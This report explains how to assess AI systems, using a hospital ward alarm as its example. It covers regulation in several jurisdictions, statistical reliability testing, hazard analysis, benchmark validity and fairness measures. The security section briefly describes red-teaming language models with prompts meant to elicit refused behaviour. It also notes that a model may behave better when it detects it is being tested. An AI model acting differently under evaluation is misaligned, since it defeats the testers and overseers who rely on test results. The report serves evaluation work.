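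The department would also have to write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had not worked on the system would have to review it. Other requirements continue after release, such as monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. For example, if a hospital ward's alarm has failed and fully testing its replacement would take three months, the officer might reasonably conclude that waiting is more dangerous than using the replacement before the test is done. The officer must report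 the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies can also run small pilots without meeting all the requirements if they limit and track the pilots.

The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to make existing high-impact uses comply, and it requires them to stop using any system that does not. This requirement binds agencies within the executive branch, but no outside regulator has to approve a system in advance. The agency that wants the software classifies and tests it, and one of its own officials decides on any waiver.

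Experience under the previous version of the rules suggests that deadlines are not always firm. At the end of 2024, agencies reported more than 200 uses that affected rights or safety, and most had received extra time to comply. The extensions did not waive the required checks, and some of the systems may have been sound, but people were subject to these systems before the agencies had completed the checks.

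### The FDA: device classes and changes approved in advance

A company that wants to sell the ward software to US hospitals may need permission from the FDA, which regulates medical devices. That depends first on whether the software counts as a device. A 2016 law excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided they can independently review the basis for each one. An alarm that a nurse has to act on within minutes is unlikely to qualify for that exclusion, and in its 2022 guidance the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device.

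The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as simple bandages, need no review before sale. Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. Class III devices, which include many that sustain life, generally need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route called De Novo, and later products can use that device as their point of comparison.

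The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k) clearance, which compares a new device with an earlier one. The comparison saves much repeated work, but it depends heavily on how well the regulator examined the earlier device. If the FDA had cleared an older deterioration alarm based on past records, it might clear a new alarm that performed equally well on similar records, even if no one had shown that either alarm helps patients.

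AI complicates this kind of review because developers often want to retrain a model after release. Normally a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. Since the law changed at the end of 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks.

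For the ward software, a plan might allow the supplier to retrain the model every six months on recent records. It would specify where the records come from, which patients' records the supplier must set aside for testing, and the minimum share of deteriorating patients that the new version must detect. Only a version that passes can go to hospitals, and it needs no further submission. If the FDA had authorised the software only for adults, the supplier could not use this plan to start selling it for children, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

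In effect, the FDA approves a test in advance and the manufacturer then runs it. Hospitals get improvements sooner, but the FDA does not see each new model before patients are exposed to it. For example, if the test includes too few patients from wards where nurses record vital signs less often, every later version could perform poorly there and still pass. A hospital with such a ward should ask to see the plan's test criteria before it accepts automatic updates.

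Federal law makes the FDA's refusals binding and prohibits selling a device without the required authorisation. The agency's public list contains only the AI devices it has authorised, so it is hard to tell how often it refuses them. Enforcement is more visible. In May 2023 the FDA sent a warning letter to iRhythm, which makes a heart monitor whose recordings are analysed by an algorithm. The FDA had cleared the monitor for patients who did not need urgent attention, and objected that the company was marketing it for high-risk patients. It also objected to changes the company had made without a new clearance.

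### When staff change the use

The iRhythm case concerned a manufacturer's marketing. The right response is less clear when the supplier changes nothing and the staff find a new use themselves. Suppose the hospital buys a tool that estimates how long each emergency patient will stay, so managers can plan beds. After a few months, nurses notice that patients with long estimates are often the sickest, and they start using the estimate to choose whom the doctor sees first.

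The software has not changed, but the existing evidence does not support its new use. A frail patient waiting for a place in a care home may have a long predicted stay without being in immediate danger. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need a doctor within minutes but go home the next day. A test showing that the tool predicts bed use accurately would not reveal either problem.

Under EU law, a system's risk category depends first on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Emergency triage is on the list of high-risk uses, but bed planning is not. The European Commission's draft guidelines say that an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. If the hospital officially adopted the nurses' practice of using the bed-planning software for triage, it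 might therefore have to produce a technical file for software it didn't build. The triage tool would probably also be a medical device, and under the EU's 2026 amendment a system in both categories follows the procedure in product law.

The original supplier would then normally have to help by providing documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. This exception is fair to a supplier who sold a bed planner in good faith, but it could leave the hospital responsible for a file it cannot complete. In that case, the sensible course is to stop the nurses using the estimate and buy a proper triage tool.

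The outcome is less clear if the hospital never makes the habit official. The habit of a few night-shift nurses may not count as the hospital changing the system's intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on such cases.

The American federal rules handle the situation more neatly, at least on paper, because their definition of "high-impact" depends on how people use the output. In a federal hospital, the bed planner would become high-impact once its estimate was a principal basis for deciding who sees a doctor first. FDA law is less direct because it depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends. Knowing that customers use a product differently does not normally create a new intended use on its own, but advertising the bed planner for triage would.

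Canada's directive applies when a system supports an administrative decision, and it requires a new assessment when the system's scope changes. Suppose a department has a tool that sorts letters by topic, and officers begin to treat one topic as a sign of fraud. The tool now affects people's claims and needs an assessment. But if the directive did not cover the tool before, there would be no earlier assessment and no scheduled review at which someone might notice the change in use.

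All four regimes depend on somebody reporting the change. The nurses may not realise they have made one, since to them they are only looking at a number that was already on the screen. The hospital could reduce the risk with little effort by writing down at approval which uses it has ruled out, showing the estimates only to bed managers, and asking ward staff after a few months how they use the tool.

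### Developers who classify their own systems

Critics can fairly object that this approach encourages developers to understate the risk of their systems. A lower risk class saves money and time, and the organization that benefits often chooses the class. A Canadian department fills in the risk questionnaire for its own system, and a US agency decides whether its own system is high-impact. In the EU, the provider decides whether its product falls under a listed high-risk use and whether an exemption applies. The FDA has more control over the class of a device, but a developer that concludes its software isn't a device may never contact the agency.

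The European Commission advises in its draft guidelines that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's examples or sales materials promote those uses. The Commission would also treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. Still, the law firm Osborne Clarke concluded from the draft that the exemption for listed uses could be narrower than many providers expect.

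A second safeguard is the written record. An EU provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release, register the system in a public database and give the reasoning to national authorities on request. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a false classification can bring penalties. Canadian departments publish their results, so journalists and the people affected can compare the answers with what they know about the system.

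These replies are strongest against a developer who lies. If a company advertises software for ranking job applicants but registers it as a filing aid, its advertising is evidence against it. The replies are weaker against a developer who honestly takes the lenient view of a borderline case, which is probably the more common problem. Each step of that developer's reasoning may look defensible, and no outsider has to read it before release.

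The European Union's 2026 amendment made such cases harder for the public to spot. Providers that use the exemption must still register, but they no longer have to include a short summary of their grounds for using it in the public database. Lawmakers wanted to cut paperwork for low-risk systems, which is reasonable if those systems are classified correctly. But the change also removes the summary for misclassified systems, where it was most useful.

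Requiring an outside body to approve every classification would solve the problem, but it would be expensive and would delay many harmless products. Checking a random sample of exempted systems would be cheaper and would give every provider some reason to expect scrutiny. The Act allows national authorities to make such checks but does not require them to. A hospital can ask the supplier for its written reasons for the classification before signing the contract, without waiting for an authority to check.

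## Evidence of reliability, safety and security

The risk class settles who must review the ward software, but the assessors still have to choose the tests and decide what result would be good enough. The hospital team's plan might look like this:

| Property | Criterion | Test | Measure | Usual threshold | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The software catches most deteriorating patients without swamping staff | Past records, then a silent evaluation | Shares of correct and false alarms | None in general use; the hospital sets one | Whether staff will act on the alarms |
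| Robustness | Performance holds when data or patients change | Altered records; another hospital's records | Drop in performance | A drop of 5–10% at most, as a rough aim | The effect of changes nobody tried |
| Safety | Every serious hazard has a working safeguard | Hazard analysis and trials with simulated faults | Failures per trial, with an upper limit | Stricter as the possible harm grows | That very rare failures do not happen |
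| Security | An intruder cannot alter or silence an alarm | Attempts to break in | Flaws found, ranked by severity | No serious flaw left open | That no undiscovered flaw remains |

CHAI's list of measures for clinical software gives a rough target for robustness but no specific benchmark for many of the other measures, so the hospital usually has to choose a number and justify it.

### Reliability

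Suppose the team runs the software on the records of 10,000 past admissions, with these results:

| | Deteriorated | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alarm | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients that the software flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of stable patients that it does not flag, 8,550 out of 9,500, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are deteriorating, 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are stable, almost 99%.

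That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of all the patients stayed stable. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the software is right for 8,950 patients, or 89.5%, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right for 95%.

Nurses will mostly notice the positive predictive value, since seven alarms in ten will take them to a patient who is not deteriorating. This value depends on how many patients deteriorate as well as on the software. If only 2% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 160 correct alarms and 980 false ones per 10,000 admissions, and only 14% of alarms would be correct. A value that a supplier measured in a hospital with sicker patients will therefore be too high for a ward where fewer patients deteriorate.

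The hospital can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score that triggers an alarm. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real deterioration index sold by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records. With the alarm set at a score of 41, the index caught 50% of deteriorations, and 6% of its alarms were correct. At 54, it caught 24% of deteriorations, and 14% of its alarms were correct. The invented software performs rather better than this. The better setting depends on how many nurses are free to answer alarms and how much harm a missed patient would suffer.

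All these percentages come from a sample, so the team should report how far chance could have moved them. For a proportion p measured on n patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.8 and n = 500, the margin is 0.035, so the interval for sensitivity runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. If the team repeated the study many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true sensitivity. The sample size is 500 rather than 10,000 because sensitivity is measured only on patients who deteriorated. The interval for specificity, which is based on the other 9,500 patients, is much narrower, at 89.4% to 90.6%.

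If the team's criterion is a sensitivity of at least 80%, the software barely passes, but its true sensitivity could easily be 77%. It would be safer to require that the lower end of the interval exceed some minimum, such as 75%. Narrowing the margin from three and a half percentage points to two would take about 1,540 deteriorations in total, or records from roughly 31,000 admissions.

If the software also displays risk as a percentage, the team should check calibration, meaning whether the stated risks match what happens. If the software is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% will deteriorate. If only 10 do, the software may still rank patients in the right order, but a doctor who takes its percentages literally will overestimate the danger.

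### Robustness

The team can test robustness to changed data by damaging copies of the records in realistic ways and running the software on them. It might delete a fifth of the blood-pressure readings or delay every laboratory result by two hours, and measure how far sensitivity falls each time. The team can also look for the smallest change that silences an alarm. If one extra heartbeat per minute is enough, the alarm depends on a difference smaller than the monitor's own error.

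Records from a new site are a harder test because they differ in ways the team would not think to simulate. The best-known example is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. From studies at three sites, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

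In a 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 admissions, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval, 0.62 to 0.64). At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, missing about 1,700 of some 2,500 patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Broader evidence is consistent with the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients, and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several possible reasons, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection,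 so the model's correct predictions could reflect that suspicion.

Performance does not always drop at new sites. Epic's deterioration index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in seven outside studies, against 0.80 in Epic's own figures. But the individual results ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 COVID patients, to 0.85, so a supplier's figure can be fair on average and still be badly wrong for one hospital's patients.

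Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The study excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the definition within their first hour, before a blood count was available.

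In the same study, the share of correct alerts depended heavily on the unit of counting. When the researchers counted each hospital visit once, 13–26% of alerts were correct at the 60% setting. When they counted every score and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2–4% were. The visit-level figure suits a hospital that silences repeat alarms, while the score-level figure is closer to what a nurse sees when scores are recalculated every 15 minutes. Many researchers evaluate such models only patient by patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reporting sensitivity and predictive value at the threshold in use, because an AUROC summarises every possible threshold and the ward will use only one.

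A hospital offered this kind of software should therefore test it on its own records, however good the supplier's study is. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model.

### Safety: hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, the team works out which errors could hurt someone and how, rather than counting errors as in reliability tests. The team first lists the parts of the system, including the laboratory feed, the alarm screen and the nurse's routine. For each part, it then asks what would happen if the output were missing, wrong or late.

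For example, if the laboratory feed stops, the software might keep showing a score based on yesterday's results. The hazard is that a patient could get worse while the screen shows a low risk. The team traces the hazard's possible causes, such as a network fault or a botched update, and its consequences, such as a nurse putting off a check. It then rates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. In this case, the patient could die, and the hospital's logs might show that the feed fails four times a year.

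Next the team looks for safeguards, preferring those that do not depend on anyone's memory. For example, the software could withhold the score when the results are too old, which is better than a warning banner and much better than a line in the training manual. The team tests the safeguard by disconnecting the feed during a trial. It also reports the remaining risks to the review board, such as results that arrive on time but belong to another patient. The team repeats this process for each hazard and revisits it whenever the system or the ward changes.

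The ratings matter because engineers usually treat risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. Safety benchmarks for AI models, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, seldom measure either properly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity, 14 of them with a principled justification. Most (81%) covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance, so a good score on these benchmarks is not evidence about other risks.

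Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those about sexual content. By refusal rate alone, sexual content looks like the slightly smaller problem. It looks like the larger one once frequency is included, because sexual requests made up 5.93% of real queries and violent ones 0.79%. The formula gives about 90 unrefused sexual requests per 10,000 queries and about 15 violent ones. (The paper prints different results for these two categories, but they do not follow from its own inputs.) The calculation is crude because it assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and omits severity.

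### Safety: the statistics of rare failures

Some failures are so serious that the team hopes to see none in testing. Suppose the team runs 3,000 trials of the alarm and all succeed. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through 3,000 trials by luck.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. The probability of success is then 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The team wants the largest p that a clean run leaves reasonably possible. By convention, it stops at the value for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

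(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is lower. At that rate, 10,000 admissions a year, with one chance of failure per admission, would mean about ten failures a year. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

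Developers of driverless cars face the same statistical problem. Waymo, for example, bases its release decisions on several criteria, not on test mileage alone.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 readings from each of 100 patients, and the software fails only on patients with a rare heart rhythm. Thirty readings from one patient then provide no more information than one reading would. The team effectively has 100 trials, and the limit rises to about 3%, or 1 in 34. Real cases usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Retesting also creates dependence. If the developer fixes each failure and runs the same 3,000 trials again, a clean result shows that the software can pass those trials, but it provides much less evidence about how the software will perform on new patients.

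A change of setting undermines the team's limit just as much, because p describes a particular mix of patients and conditions. Suppose the team ran every trial in the daytime, when laboratory results arrive promptly. At night they arrive late, and the software then fails for 2% of patients. If a tenth of admissions come at night, the overall failure rate is 1 in 500, twice that limit. The arithmetic was correct, but the trials never included the condition that causes the failure. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice a failure, which is doubtful if the software fails by producing no output.

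### Security

A security review starts with a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want, who the attacker might be and how they could get in. An attacker of the ward software might target, for example, patients' records, the alarm threshold or the alarm itself. The attacker could be a criminal gang seeking a ransom, or a former employee whose account still works. They could get in through routes such as the supplier's maintenance connection or the laboratory feed.

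The team can use this to write criteria specific enough to test. For example, only two named administrators may change the alarm threshold, and the ward must get a warning within five minutes if someone interrupts the feed.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a copy of the system with the hospital's permission and report the weaknesses they find, ranked by severity. Red-teaming is broader: experts try to make the system fail by any means within agreed rules. For a language model, this includes using prompts to get it to do something it should refuse. Teams often measure the share of attempts that succeed and the time and skill needed to succeed. A common rule is that the system can be released only once every serious flaw is resolved and someone has formally accepted any remaining minor ones.

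Finding a flaw is strong evidence that a system is insecure, because anyone can repeat the attack to confirm it, but finding none is only weak evidence that the system is secure. The testers may have had three days and no access to the code, while a criminal may have months, and new methods of attack appear after the test ends. The formula for rare failures doesn't help here, because attackers don't choose their attempts at random. If 3,000 attempts fail and the next one works, the attacker will use that one repeatedly. A general-purpose model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

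The hospital can make a report of no flaws more informative by recording how long the testers worked, what access they had and what they tried. It can also plant some harmless flaws beforehand. If the testers find only six out of ten planted flaws, they have probably missed some real ones too, and a report that they found no real flaws deserves less weight.

### The validity of AI benchmarks

A precise and repeatable result is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Epic's deterioration index predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, so a patient who gets worse but recovers on the ward because a nurse noticed in time counts as stable. When intensive care is full, doctors may transfer fewer patients, which lowers the number of recorded deteriorations even though patients are no healthier. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality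 it is supposed to represent.

The problem is greater for language models, since qualities such as "safety" and "bias" are harder to define than a transfer to intensive care. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the articles cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. The reviewers sometimes coded the same article differently, which makes the exact percentages less certain than they look, but the share of articles using statistics is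 so low that this matters little.

While Bean and colleagues looked at how researchers build benchmarks, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked at the results in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, after dropping eight for technical reasons, checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning generally did, but benchmarks of refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often did not, and the correlation between two of their rankings was frequently close to zero or negative.

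Scores on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. A typical question is who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, so readers may mistake a measure of reasoning for a measure of fairness.

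Two benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to rank models alike, and a shared format predicted this about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues do not blame every weak correlation on poor construction. "Safety" may cover several unrelated qualities, in which case two sound benchmarks could disagree. Either way, a good score on one safety benchmark gives an assessor little reason to expect a good score on another.

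Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, traced part of the disagreement to how benchmarks score answers. They separated five safety benchmarks, all based on AI companies' rules about harmful use, into their questions and their scorers, which are language models with instructions for grading answers. They collected answers from 13 open models and had all five scorers grade the same answers. For one set of questions, the benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four labeled between 12% and 45% unsafe.

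Overall, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the questions did, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because they tested few models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks. The rankings of those in the middle varied more, and one model adapted for finance spanned nine of the thirteen ranks depending on the combination of questions and scorer. An assessor could reasonably use such benchmarks to rule out a model that does badly on all of them, but should not choose between two mid-ranked models on the basis of a few points' difference.

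Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A model may have seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination, and can then score well from memory. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists contamination alongside wrong answer keys and scores that shift sharply when someone rewords a question or changes the names in an arithmetic problem. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so alike that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of saturation, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

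### Current guidance on testing

Standards bodies have responded to these problems, mostly with drafts and voluntary advice. The most direct response is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The guide advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, to inspect the questions by hand where possible, and to check for contamination and saturation. If software grades the answers, the guide recommends comparing its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. That check might well have exposed the scorer that judged nearly every answer unsafe.

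The guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it closely may still have little evidence about safety or security. ISO and IEC are developing a separate specification on red-teaming.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026, covering the process from setting objectives to reporting results. A companion report on statistics, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, running the same questions many times would measure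 the first accuracy very precisely. The second would still have a margin of error of about five and a half percentage points, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore not be clear on the wider population, which is what most buyers care about.

NIST has also started a programme to limit contamination by testing models on data their developers have not seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme begins with image analysis.

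Other guidance concerns whole systems. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), a specification for testing AI systems, bases the choice of tests on a system's risks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Comments on the draft closed in October. NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing, red-teaming and field tests in which people use the system in realistic conditions. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* said that red-teaming and field testing can reveal previously unknown effects.

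None of this guidance sets the hospital's thresholds, and most of the detailed advice is about language models, not software that predicts deterioration. But the hospital can adopt the practice of writing down, before any test, what the test is supposed to measure and which decision depends on it. If the team had to write "deterioration means transfer to intensive care", a doctor on the review board would probably object to that definition before anyone ran the software on 10,000 records.

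## Evidence of fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight

The ward software caught 400 of the 500 patients who deteriorated in the hospital's past records. Because that total can hide a difference between groups, the team also calculates the rate for each group. The software caught 252 of 300 patients in group A (84%) and 148 of 200 in group B (74%). Whether this difference makes the software unfair depends partly on which definition of fairness the hospital uses, and the hospital usually can't satisfy every definition. Privacy, transparency and human oversight have few agreed measures, and assessors often accept a document where they could have run a test.

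### Three measures of fairness

Most fairness tests compare groups in one of three ways:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(alarm, given A) = P(alarm, given B) | The software flags the same share of each group |
| Equal error rates | P(alarm, given deteriorated and A) = P(alarm, given deteriorated and B), and the same for stable patients | It misses the same share of deteriorating patients in each group, and raises false alarms for the same share of stable ones |
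| Equal predictive value | P(deteriorated, given alarm and A) = P(deteriorated, given alarm and B) | An alarm is equally likely to be correct in each group |

Researchers call these demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Equal selection rates make little sense for a ward alarm, because a group whose patients deteriorate more often needs more alarms. The hospital's figures of 84% and 74% cover only the half of the error-rate measure that deals with missed patients.

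### What the ten-point gap shows

Both percentages come from samples, so the gap between them has a margin of error too. For two independent groups, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/300 + 0.74 × 0.26/200) ≈ 0.074.

The gap is therefore 10 points, with an interval from about 2.6 to 17.4. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the interval excludes zero, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If the criterion allows a gap of up to five points, the board can't tell from these records whether the software meets it, because the true gap could be three points or fifteen. The board could ask for more records. If it has to decide now, it should treat the criterion as unmet, because the supplier is the one asking for approval.

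The team can't tell the cause from the gap alone either. Perhaps more patients in group B stay on a ward where nurses record vital signs less often. The team can check by comparing the groups within each ward. If the gap disappears, recording vital signs more often may help more than retraining the model. Whatever the cause, the software will keep missing more patients in group B until somebody fixes the problem.

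The team should show the board the ratio of detection rates and the ratio of miss rates, because the first can make the groups sound close to equal when the second does not. The ratio of detection rates is 74/84, or 0.88. The software misses 26% of deteriorating patients in group B and 16% in group A, so a deteriorating patient in group B is about 1.6 times as likely to be missed. The board should also know how many comparisons the team made, because a team that compares twenty pairs of groups with no real differences can expect about one interval to exclude zero by chance.

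### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the supplier removes the gap, and the software now has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in every group. In one group 4% of patients deteriorate, and in another 8% do. Per 10,000 patients in each, the results are:

| | 4% deteriorate | 8% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients | 400 | 800 |
| Correct alarms | 320 | 640 |
| False alarms | 960 | 920 |
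| Share of patients flagged | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 25% | 41% |

The groups have equal error rates but different selection rates and predictive values. Nurses who mostly look after the first group will find that three in four alarms are false, and may start to answer alarms more slowly.

No adjustment gets round this completely. Let p be the share of a group that deteriorates and PPV the positive predictive value of its alarms. Dividing correct alarms by false ones gives

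PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × [sensitivity/(1 − specificity)].

Equal error rates make the last bracket the same for both groups, so if p differs, PPV must differ too, unless the software never raises a false alarm or never catches anyone. Alexandra Chouldechova published this version of the impossibility result in 2016. The same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores.

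Both papers followed a public argument about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *EAIIM* (Oliveira, Francisco and colleagues) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants high-risk, against 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the proper test was equal predictive value. ProPublica thought error rates mattered more because a wrong score could affect someone's sentence. Recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, so an imperfect score could not have equalised both predictive value and error rates.

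A common reply to the impossibility result is that people should choose the fairness measure according to the harm each type of error causes. On a hospital ward, a missed patient may die, while a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes, which is a good reason to prioritize equal sensitivity and monitor the other measures. In a court, a false alarm may keep someone in jail, so false alarms deserve more weight.

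The result also rules out only exact equality. If 4% of one group and 5% of the other deteriorated, the shares of alarms that were correct would be 25% and 30%, and a board might reasonably accept that difference.

A deeper objection is that p itself comes from records that may be wrong. Courts record arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If doctors are slower to transfer patients in group B to intensive care, and the hospital counts only transfers as deteriorations, then p is too low for group B and every fairness figure will be affected by the error. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem in a program widely used in American health care, which predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because less money was being spent on Black patients, they were sicker than white patients with the same score.

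Some statisticians and philosophers deny that unequal error rates show unfairness at all. The software will make more errors in a group with many borderline patients, even if it gives identical scores to patients with identical readings. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it is less help to the hospital, which is responsible for the patients the software misses.

Developers have tried to narrow such gaps in many ways, such as rebalancing the training data or adjusting the scores for each group. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. All used group measures like those above, and 85% reported less bias. But all the studies used existing records, and none tested its method in a working clinic.

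### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor reports the selection rate for each sex and racial group, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

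The impact ratio compares groups' selection rates and ignores whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would do very well. When a tool gives each applicant a score, the ratio can also miss unequal interview rates, because the auditor counts the share of each group above the median even if the employer only interviews the top tenth. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the top 100 consists of 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

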